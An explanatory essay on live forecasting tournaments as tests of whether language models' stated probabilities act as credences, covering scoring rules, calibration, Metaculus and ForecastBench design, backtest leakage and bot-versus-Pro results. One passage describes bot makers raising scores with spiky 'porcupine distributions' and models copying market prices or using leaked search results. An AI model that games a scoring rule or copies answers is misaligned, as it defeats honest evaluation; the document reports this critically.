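# Live forecasting tournaments as tests of language model probability judgments

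## What would make a model's forecast a credence?

In a live forecasting tournament, entrants assign probabilities to future events, and the organizer scores those probabilities once the outcomes are known. The entrants used to be people, but since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has also run tournaments for bots, which are programs that gather news about a question, pass it to a large language model and submit the number it returns. Researchers who study language models like these tournaments because a model cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. They want to know whether the model's numbers behave like degrees of belief.

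In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked the bots whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. The Pentagon uses this label, and it counts against a company in defense procurement. Metaculus enters its own bots, nearly all with the same prompt. The prompt begins "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job," then gives the question, the exact criteria for a Yes and a summary of recent news. The model has to write how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that results in a No and one that results in a Yes. It must end with a line in the form "Probability: ZZ%".

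Suppose one attempt ended with a forecast of 62%. The figure is made up, but the question and the prompt are real. The question later resolved Yes, so the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, but when the model wrote it, there was no right answer to report. What did the 62% express?

### The written number, the next word and the belief

One candidate is a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most importantly, a credence guides the holder's other judgments and choices. Someone with a credence of 0.62 that the label will still be in force on May 1 would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is, but would not pay 70 cents. She would be a little surprised to hear that a court had struck the label down, and if she sold software to the Pentagon, she would take the label's 0.62 chance of surviving into account in her plans.

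The tournament collects stated probabilities, the numbers a model writes when someone asks how likely an event is. These numbers may or may not come from credences.

A language model also assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and people often mistake these probabilities for the model's confidence. At the point where the answer goes, it might give "60" a probability of 0.3, "62" a probability of 0.2 and "65" a probability of 0.15. The software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. Each number is the probability that a particular token comes next, not a probability about Anthropic.

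*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines how researchers try to infer a credence from such outputs. Its running example is whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and take the reply at face value. But the reply is randomly sampled, so even if the model has a credence, the reply may give a nearby value instead.

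A researcher can instead ask a hundred times and count. If 95 answers name Fincher, the credence is supposedly about 95%. The trouble is that the spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature, T, which the user picks. The model gives each token k a raw score x, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

p(k) = exp(x(k)/T) / Σ exp(x(i)/T).

At a low temperature T, the top-scoring token gets nearly all the probability and the hundred answers agree, but they scatter when T is high. Changing T doesn't change the model, so the number of times an answer appears cannot simply be the model's confidence in it. Keeling and Street think a researcher can avoid this distortion by sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, normally 1. They still find no positive account of why the frequency of an answer should track a credence.

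The remaining method is to ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and read off the probability of the token "Yes". But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the claim, so the researcher has to add up their probabilities. Some probability also goes to irrelevant words, so she divides that sum by the total for all the yes-words and no-words. "Probably" and "unsure" belong to neither group and express attitudes of their own, and nobody has a good rule for combining, say, 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Rewording the question also changes all the figures. Keeling and Street could not find a principle for converting token probabilities, which attach to strings, into credences, which attach to claims.

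"On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models" concludes that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual measurements might be wrong even if credences exist. A tournament takes the probabilities a model states at face value, with some repetition. Metaculus's own bots, for example, generally forecast five times and submit an aggregate.

### The skeptical view and the functional view

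A skeptic says that the 62% is only text that resembles a forecast. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London made the classic case for this view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences and cannot use the concepts of true and false in anything like the way people do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that because developers train models to predict tokens at every stage, any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. On that account, the model that wrote 62% had at most a belief about what figure tends to come at the end of a passage like the one it was writing.

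The Metaculus prompt strengthens the skeptic's case. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a chatbot as playing a part in a dialogue and refining the part as the conversation goes on. The prompt "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job" assigns the model such a part. On this view, the model could answer 62% without holding that credence, just as a novelist can write a forecaster who says 62% without having any opinion on defense procurement.

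Good results do not refute this. As Keeling and Street point out, machine learning researchers themselves concede that a model could produce well-behaved probabilities by imitating a person whose probabilities are well behaved. That is probably the skeptic's best argument, because it accepts any score the bots may achieve. It is weaker on live questions than elsewhere, though. To imitate a good forecaster on a question that has only just opened, a model has to work out what a good forecaster would make of this week's news, and it is hard to see how it could do that reliably without weighing the news. (Unless someone else's forecast is in the search results, in which case it can just copy.)

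How a model was trained also doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) call it a philosophical mistake to infer how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, but whether it does is an empirical question. Shanahan has since narrowed his claim. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he regretted wording that seemed to rule out calling models intelligent, and stressed that a language model in the strict sense is a function that does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. A forecasting bot is such a system, so a conclusion about the function alone does not automatically apply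 to the bot.

On the functional view, a state is a belief because of the role it plays, regardless of what it consists of or how it came about. If a model's forecast responds to evidence, fits with the model's other answers and predicts what the model will choose, then it plays the role of a credence, and there is no further fact for the skeptic to deny. This view is vague until someone specifies the role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism alone does not settle whether AI agents have beliefs. Agents built on language models seem to qualify more or less directly if the role is drawn from everyday talk about belief, but they may not if it is drawn from an empirical theory of human cognition, because their internal workings are so different from ours.

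Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, specified the role a credence should play and tested whether a language model's answers fit it. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they gave the language model 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rough rating, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision. They then fitted a statistical model that assumes a single hidden number per case lies behind all 16 answers, with each decision becoming more likely as that number rises. If the answers were inconsistent with one another, one number per case could not reproduce them.

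Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much poorer for weak models. Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision in different ways. "Act if the probability is above 33%", "a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm" and "this bet wins two points or loses one" all call for the same choices from anyone who maximizes expected value. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B shifted their threshold with the wording, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, largely did not.

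The most important result for tournaments is that, for the best models, the plain numerical answer alone gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Keeling and Street's worry about taking a model's reply at face value was reasonable in 2024 and looks less pressing for current models. It still applies, though, because Keeling and Street had in mind a mental state that causes behavior, whereas Smolin and Wilder show only that a summary number predicts behavior. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a skeptic could accept every result and still decline to call it belief. They also did not use live questions.

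Herrmann and Levinstein require four things of a belief-like state in a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model relies on the state when it works out what to do. They would look for such a state inside the network, because they doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs. Live tournaments can provide a good deal of evidence about whether a model's probabilities fit the world and each other, but very little about use, because the model writes its probability last and doesn't bet or plan based on it. Experiments like Smolin and Wilder's provide better evidence about use.

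### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot show that 62% was right. Over many questions, a scoring rule can show which of two forecasters did better. Write p for the forecast and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happens and o = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

B = (p − o)²,

averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The log score is

L = ln p if the event happens, and L = ln(1 − p) if it does not.

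A higher log score is better, and 0 is perfect. The 62% forecast on Anthropic would earn a Brier score of 0.14 and a log score of −0.48. The two rules differ most on confident errors. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, barely better than the 0.998 for saying 99.9%. The log scores for those errors are −4.6 and −6.9, and at 100% the log score is minus infinity. Metaculus bases its tournament scores on the logarithm, including the peer score, which compares a forecaster with the other participants.

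Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it holds. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let the forecaster's credence be q and its report p. By its own lights, its expected score is

E(B) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than the credence makes the expected score worse. A forecaster with a credence of 0.62 has an expected score of 0.236 if it reports 62% and 0.314 if it reports 90%.

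Not every plausible score has this property. If the organizer used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster with a credence of 0.62 in Yes would have an expected penalty of 0.47 for reporting it honestly and 0.38 for reporting 100%. Anyone who thought Yes was more likely than No would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 100%.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest if they want a good score. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an experimenter can elicit people's real credences by paying them according to their Brier scores, but a model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. A proper score still measures a model's forecasts fairly, but it does not guarantee that the model was trying to score well.

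### Calibration and discrimination

A good average score depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability, for instance, happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 questions, of which 50 turn out Yes. Ann says 50% to every question. She is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happened, but her forecasts are useless because they don't show which events are more likely. Her Brier score is 0.25. Ben says 80% to fifty of the questions, and 40 of those happen. He says 20% to the other fifty, and 10 of those happen. He is also calibrated, and he scores 0.16. Carl sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 95% and 5%. He discriminates as well as Ben but is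 badly calibrated, so he scores 0.18. Someone who knew Carl's habits could repair his forecasts by moving them toward 50%, but nobody could repair Ann's, because they contain no information about which events are more likely.

Calibration alone is poor evidence of credence. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A program that output 33% for every question, regardless of its content, would have been calibrated over the whole set, with a Brier score of about 0.22, even though it had no credence about any of the events.

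### What to test for

If stated probabilities do a credence's job, a tournament should be able to catch them at it in several ways.

1. They should be accurate, with real discrimination, on events that the model cannot have seen. Tests on past events are weaker evidence because of leakage, where news of the outcome reaches the model through its training data or its search results.
2. They should be sincere. A forecaster that shades its number toward 50% for safety, or away from it to win a prize, is reporting something other than its credence.
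3. They should be stable. The same model with the same information should give roughly the same number on a second run.
4. They should cohere. The probability that Anthropic carries the label on May 1 and wins its case in court by June cannot exceed the probability that it carries the label on May 1.
5. They should respond in proportion to other people's forecasts. A crowd's estimate is evidence, so seeing it ought to move the number, by more when the crowd is likely to know something that the model does not. Ignoring it is a fault, and so is copying it.
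6. They should belong to something. If a bot averages five runs of three models and then applies a statistical correction, somebody has to be able to say whose credence the final number is.

Failing one of these does not show that a model has no credences. People fail most of them, contradicting themselves across related questions and answering differently when the wording changes, yet hardly anyone concludes that people have no degrees of belief. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein treat their own four requirements as matters of degree, so that the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

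A failure can also come from how a belief is reported, even when the belief itself is intact. A thermometer with a misprinted scale still responds to heat. Smolin and Wilder found something similar in the weaker models they tested. These models' decisions varied with a common hidden quantity, but their thresholds did not match the probabilities in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities.

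Unstable answers are ambiguous in another way. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. That could mean that the model has no settled credence. It could equally mean that each run forms its own credence, as two jurors might after hearing the same evidence. The variation would then be evidence against attributing a credence to the model, but not against attributing one to each run.

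Passing one test also proves little. A bot that copies the market price will be accurate and stable without having a view of its own. The program that always writes 33% gives the same answer on every run. Several failures with a common cause would count heavily against reading the forecasts as credences, for example if the numbers change with the phrasing of the question but barely respond to news.

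## How do live forecasting tournaments work?

The two major live tests are FutureEval, Metaculus's bot tournament, and ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They differ in where the questions come from, what information a model receives and how the organizers turn its answers into a ranking. These details determine how much we can conclude from a good score.

### One question through FutureEval

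The question about Anthropic's standing with the Pentagon was one of 327 that Metaculus asked bots between January 7 and April 15, 2026. Metaculus writes some questions for its bot tournaments and takes others from its main site, where people also forecast. Each question has a title, a paragraph of background, exact criteria for resolving it, and fine print for edge cases. The organizers still annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the other 297, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A little over half of the questions asked for a yes or no. Another 31% asked for a number, such as the average price of gasoline in April, and 13% for a choice among several options.

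Metaculus released one question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after an hour and a half. Because the window was so short, all the bots had roughly the same news available when they forecast, and a person would find it exhausting to do a bot's work by hand.

During those 90 minutes, the bot researches the question. Most of Metaculus's own bots get a news summary from a search service called AskNews. Outside entries can be far more elaborate. GreeneiBot2, according to its maker, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages linked in the question, and has a model read them.

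Metaculus's bots then pass the news to their language model in the standard job-interview prompt, which includes today's date and a statement that the question's criteria have not yet been satisfied. The prompt also says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world changes slowly most of the time. This is probably good advice, but it means that a bot's caution about dramatic change comes partly from Metaculus's prompt.

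The bot submits its number through Metaculus's software interface. Only the forecast standing at the close counts, so the bot does not have to update it as news comes in. The Anthropic question resolved in May, and Metaculus allowed until May 31 for the remaining questions to resolve.

### The peer score

Once the answer is known, Metaculus compares each bot with the rest of the field. Let p(i) be the probability that bot i gave to the outcome that occurred. Its peer score on the question is

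S(i) = 100 × [ln p(i) − average of ln p(j) over all other participants j].

Metaculus calls this a spot peer score when it uses only the forecasts standing at one moment, as it does here.

Suppose one bot forecast 62% on the Anthropic question and three others forecast 50%, 70% and 40%. The question resolved Yes, so the first bot's log score is −0.478, the others' log scores average −0.655, and the first bot's peer score is about +17.7. If the question had resolved No, the first bot's peer score would have been about −16.5.

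The peer scores on each question add up to zero. When an event surprises everyone, all the log scores are bad, but a bot that was less wrong than the others still gets a positive peer score. Peer scores therefore adjust for difficulty, unlike raw Brier scores. However, they also depend on how good the other forecasters are. The crowd forecast on the main Metaculus site averages a peer score of 14.8, which is very good, but a bot that scores 14.8 against other bots is not necessarily as good as that crowd.

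Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, so a bot cannot win by answering a few questions and getting lucky. It also gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are likely to be related.

Numeric questions have caused scoring problems. A bot answers them with a whole probability distribution, and its score depends on how much probability it put near the true value. When Metaculus asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, the question format allowed fractions, although the answer had to be a whole number. Some bot makers noticed that they could raise their scores on such questions by putting all the probability on whole numbers, producing a spiky graph that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". People who draw their forecasts on a screen cannot easily do this. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers,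 because the spikes raised scores without showing forecasting skill. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so bots escape the penalty for their worst answers.

### The hidden human forecasts

Peer scores among bots only compare the bots with each other, so Metaculus also pays a group of human forecasters, called Pros, for comparison. It chooses them for their track records and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 100 questions drawn at random, with some scheduling constraints, from the bots' upcoming questions. One question proved too ambiguous to resolve, so the comparison uses the other 99.

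The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus kept the Pros' tournament private so that bots could not copy their forecasts, and it also hid the bots' forecasts from the Pros. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, so they worked more like a team than like ten independent forecasters.

Metaculus then compared a bot team with the Pro team. It picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the comparison questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the head-to-head score is

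H = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the bots had said 62% and the Pros 70% on the Anthropic question, the bots would have scored −12.1.

The Pros and the bots worked under different conditions, so a reader could object that the comparison is unfair to either group. The Pros had 48 times as long. The bots could run dozens of searches at once, and their makers could improve them throughout the season.

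### MiniBench and the model leaderboard

Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 questions each, so that bot makers can learn whether a change helped without waiting for a four-month season to end. Software writes and resolves all of the questions, and Metaculus expects somewhat noisier results for that reason. Results from only 60 questions would be noisy anyway.

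Neither tournament measures the language model alone. An outside bot's score also depends on its scaffold, which is everything in the bot except the model, including searches, prompts, averaging and any statistical correction. Bot makers can also change models mid-season, so one entry in the final table may cover several different systems. Results are easier to interpret for the 65 bots that Metaculus itself entered in the spring, because those bots stayed the same all season and used the same prompt with different models or, in some cases, different search services.

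In February 2026, Metaculus introduced a model leaderboard that extends this approach beyond the tournament. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the organizers run the major models with a fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions and rank the models as the questions resolve. A model appears once it has enough scored forecasts. The leaderboard is a better guide than the tournament to differences between models, but a worse guide to what someone can build with them.

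### ForecastBench

FutureEval depends on people to write many of its questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) described a system that collects questions automatically every night and draws a new set from them every two weeks. The first sets had 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events. The redesigned version of October 2025 has 500 questions a round (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

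Half of the questions are market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data. For the round of September 28, 2025, the software used a template and records from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, to generate a question about whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30-day period over the previous year.

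Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that FRI draws the questions ten days before the forecasts are due but publishes them only at midnight on the due date. Teams then have 24 hours to submit all 500 forecasts. The ten days let FRI survey people on the same questions when it wants a human comparison, and the 24-hour limit leaves little time to game the system. FRI starts resolving the forecasts after 14 days and puts a new entrant on the main leaderboard after 50 days, because it found that it needs about that long to estimate performance reliably.

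For the Philippine question, the prompt includes the recent number of riots and an explanation of that figure. For market questions, the prompt on the Baseline leaderboard, which tests models without tools, leaves out the market price. On the Tournament leaderboard, which allows any scaffold, FRI's prompt includes the price, usually from ten days earlier. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied the price, so the Baseline results are better evidence of a model's own judgment on these questions.

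Nobody will know until 2030 whether a forecast of "no" on the Mars question was right. In the original design, Karger and colleagues therefore scored forecasts on open market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, then replaced that score with one based on the outcome when the question resolved. This provides an early score, but until the question resolves, a model scores well by agreeing with the crowd, whether or not the crowd is right.

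### The difficulty adjustment and the Brier Index

A model released in 2026 cannot enter a 2024 round, because the answers are already known. Models therefore answer different sets of questions, and a raw Brier score would favor models that were given easier ones.

FRI corrects for this by estimating how hard each question was. On a market question it uses the market's own Brier score. If the price implied 90% and the event happened, the market scored 0.01 and the question counts as easy. If the event did not happen, the market scored 0.81 and the question counts as very hard. On dataset questions there is no market, so FRI estimates the difficulty from the entrants' scores. It fits a model of the form

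B(i, j) = a(i) + d(j) + error,

where B(i, j) is the Brier score of forecaster i on question j, a(i) is a number for the forecaster and d(j) is a number for the question. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model.

Suppose one forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.28 on questions with an estimated difficulty of 0.30, and another averages 0.07 on questions with an estimated difficulty of 0.05. The second has a much better raw score, but after subtracting the estimated difficulty, the first is 0.02 better than that estimate and the second is 0.02 worse. FRI reports the adjusted results on the usual Brier scale.

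The adjustment relies on forecasters who answered questions in more than one round. Suppose model A took part in a round with the human experts and model B later took part in a round with A. FRI can then compare B with the experts through A, though any error in either comparison carries over to the result. FRI uses this method to compare current models with superforecasters, people who earned the name through their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between them is therefore extrapolated entirely through the models in between.

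Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this point and others. Model developers now know the question templates and data sources, so they can prepare for dataset questions in ways the superforecasters could not. FRI also gave the superforecasters many questions under time pressure and did not let them work in teams, although research suggests that they do best in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how they compare with models, but it describes the design fairly.

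Since March 2026, the leaderboard has displayed a Brier Index in place of the adjusted Brier score B:

Brier Index = (1 − √B) × 100.

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced an index that converts Brier scores to a scale on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. They did so because squared probabilities mean little to most people. A Brier score of 0.16 becomes 60, 0.09 becomes 70 and 0.04 becomes 80. A forecaster who said 70% for every event that happened and 30% for every event that didn't would have an index of 70. The index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right, since someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything else is on the right side every time and has an index of 51.

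Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim after two readers objected. With a single question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards extreme forecasts. The flaw matters little in practice because FRI takes the square root only after averaging over all the questions, so the ranking is the same as with the adjusted Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues also calculate that with ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to what the forecaster actually believes.

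The leaderboard gives market and dataset questions equal total weight, regardless of how many of each have resolved. When fewer market questions have resolved, each one counts for more, so a few surprising outcomes among them can change an entrant's ranking substantially.

### Prophet Arena and FutureX

Prophet Arena also takes its questions from prediction markets, but it fixes the news sources that the models can use, so it tests how well a model weighs evidence rather than how well it finds it. Prophet Arena's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* gives the Brier score as the default and adds other measures drawn from statistics, utility theory and psychometrics.

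Researchers at ByteDance and several universities launched FutureX in 2025 to test agents that search the web. It gathers new questions automatically every day. Agents mostly answer with an outcome, such as a name, a ranking or a figure, so FutureX measures whether they can predict events but provides little evidence about their stated probabilities.

### Why tests on past events mislead

Researchers often avoid this wait by testing models on events that have already happened. In a backtest, the researcher picks a past date, tries to restrict the model to what was known then, and scores its forecasts at once. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* why backtests are hard to do properly.

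The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher who knows that she did not puts the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a Yes could not have been confirmed yet. A model that has the test date can therefore deduce that the answer is No. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known backtest set, and at least 10% in another, had similar problems.

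When researchers write questions afterwards from news reports, the questions can hint at their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the questions from that dataset right by exploiting shortcuts.

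A forecaster without news is at a serious disadvantage, so researchers let the model search but limit the results to pages from before the chosen date. Search engines apply this limit badly, because a page can keep its original date after someone updates it, or carry a sidebar of current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, with results restricted to January through September 2024. One page with a stated date of January 14 highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

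Removing such pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine still selects and ranks the old pages that remain. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Although each page could be old, their high ranking can be a clue to what happened later. Filtering can also introduce bias. If an old article pointed toward the wrong outcome and someone later updated it, the filter removes the whole article, so the forecaster never sees evidence that would have misled it at the time.

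The last source of leakage is the model's own training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as guidance for users, but they don't guarantee that the model has no later information. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that the answer could have been a guess, since people were already discussing the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

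### An audit of leaked search results

Bridgewater, an investment firm, has published the best figures on how much leakage gets through when researchers try hard to stop it. Its AIA Forecaster combines several searching agents with a final statistical correction. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested the system mostly on past questions and audited the search results.

They found the same kinds of failure. When the system searched for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry as of July 21, 2024, the search service returned a July 2025 price from a live display on a finance page. A query about a chess player's rating returned a Wikipedia article that described his results from months after the cutoff.

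To count such cases, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag every search result that seemed to contain later information. It flagged 236 of 4,411. They then checked 502 results by hand and found real leaks in 16 of the 81 flagged results and nine of the 421 unflagged ones. From these figures they estimated that the 236 flags included about 47 real leaks and that the model had missed another 26, for a total of 73, or about 1.65% of all search results.

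The true figure may be higher. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the sample seems to have included extra flagged results. If both come from the same pool, applying the leak rate among the sample's unflagged results (9 in 421) to the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set gives about 89 missed leaks instead of 26, and a total leak rate of about 3%. This estimate is also rough because it rests on nine cases.

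Whichever figure is right, the flagged leaks barely improved this system's score. Without the final correction steps, its Brier score on past ForecastBench questions was 0.1159. Removing every flagged response raised it to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Neither check removes unflagged leaks, but it would take many of them to overturn the result.

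The same safeguards failed with a different underlying model. On 1,610 past questions from a prediction market, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a Brier score of 0.1076. This was better than every other model in the comparison and better than the market price, which scored 0.1106. Alur and colleagues found that 17.09% of the model's news queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and they call the performance a mirage. The share of questions affected is higher because a forecaster makes several queries per question. If leaks occurred independently, four or five queries would be enough to give most questions at least one leak.

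Leakage varied by model, which is more worrying than the 1.65% average because a backtest can rank the wrong model first even if the typical leak rate is low. A model whose queries happen to return updated pages, and which makes good use of them, will look like a better forecaster than it is.

Small margins are especially vulnerable to leaked answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses published by Metaculus, discusses a claim that a model beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The review calls contamination through misdated search results plausible in this case. A leak that turns a 50% forecast into a confident correct one lowers the average Brier score over 177 questions by up to 0.0014, so two such leaks could produce the whole margin.

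### What live testing costs

Live questions remove all these forms of leakage about the outcome, but a model could still look up someone else's forecast. The main drawback of live tests is that they are slow. A researcher who changes a prompt can rerun a backtest in an afternoon, but a live test of the same change takes weeks or months. Researchers also cannot rerun a live test on the same questions when a better model appears, so the results always describe models that are at least slightly old. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, with 250 market questions a night for a week in August 2025. Only 64 of the markets had closed by August 26.

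Luck can strongly affect the results when a tournament has few questions. In spring 2026, the average head-to-head score between Metaculus's bot team and its Pros was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. The width of the interval implies that scores on individual questions typically differed from the average by about 18 points. If the true difference were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need roughly 800 questions to get an interval that excludes zero. At 100 Pro questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than two and a half years, and the bots would change during that time.

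Luck is harder to rule out when a tournament has many entrants. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, 2026. If all 527 were exactly as good as some benchmark, about 26 would still score significantly better or worse than it at the usual 5% level.

The number of questions also overstates how much evidence there is, because outcomes are related. A war in the Middle East could decide questions about oil, gasoline, inflation and interest rates all at once, and a bot that misjudged the war would get them all wrong. If the scores on n questions each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

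(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 99 questions and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the average is as uncertain as it would be with about 33 independent questions. Metaculus's weights reduce this problem for the bot-only questions, but the questions shared with the Pros all have equal weight. Confidence intervals that treat the questions as independent are therefore probably too narrow.

Finally, live tests mostly score short-range forecasts. All the scored questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were about events due by the end of May. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that those resolved so far are mostly dataset questions with the shortest horizons. Plentiful historical data and clear base rates help a model most on these questions. Forecasting next month's bond yields well is therefore weak evidence that a model can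 forecast the next decade.

Long-range questions that resolve early are also a biased sample. The Mars question can resolve Yes on any day before 2030 but can resolve No only at the deadline. Early results on questions of this kind are all Yes, so a forecaster that gives high probabilities to dramatic events will look better than it should until the deadlines pass. The ten-year questions in ForecastBench's first round, from July 2024, have deadlines in 2034.

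## How accurate are model forecasts on live questions?

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the best language models available, in a three-month forecasting tournament on Metaculus. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of answering 50% to every question, and it was significantly worse than the median forecast of the human crowd. Language models were doing far better on professional exams, and Schoenegger and Park suggested that they might have memorized some of the answers. Three years later, a team of the best bots forecasts about as well as the humans Metaculus pays as a benchmark.

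### Bots against Pros, season by season

Metaculus has compared a team of top bots with its Pros since the third quarter of 2024. The table gives the bot team's head-to-head score for each season. A negative score means the Pros did better. The first five rows come from Metaculus and the last from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The right-hand column translates each score into a probability. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, a bot team with that score on the question gave it the probability shown.

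| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where the Pros said 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) | 80% |

In the first four seasons, the bots did not seem to be catching up, but they may not have been falling behind either. Metaculus points out that a constant true score of −15 fits inside all four intervals.

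Metaculus kept a simple GPT-4o bot in the tournament with nearly the same prompt throughout. It fell from 4th among the bots in Q3 2024 to 17th in Q4 and 44th out of 45 in Q1 2025, so the other bots were probably improving. Metaculus offered two reasons why the gap between the bots and the Pros still did not shrink. Multiple-choice questions first appeared in Q1 2025, and the bot team scored −37.5 on them, compared with −9.8 on yes-or-no questions. The Pros had also practiced working as a team and had better AI tools for their own research.

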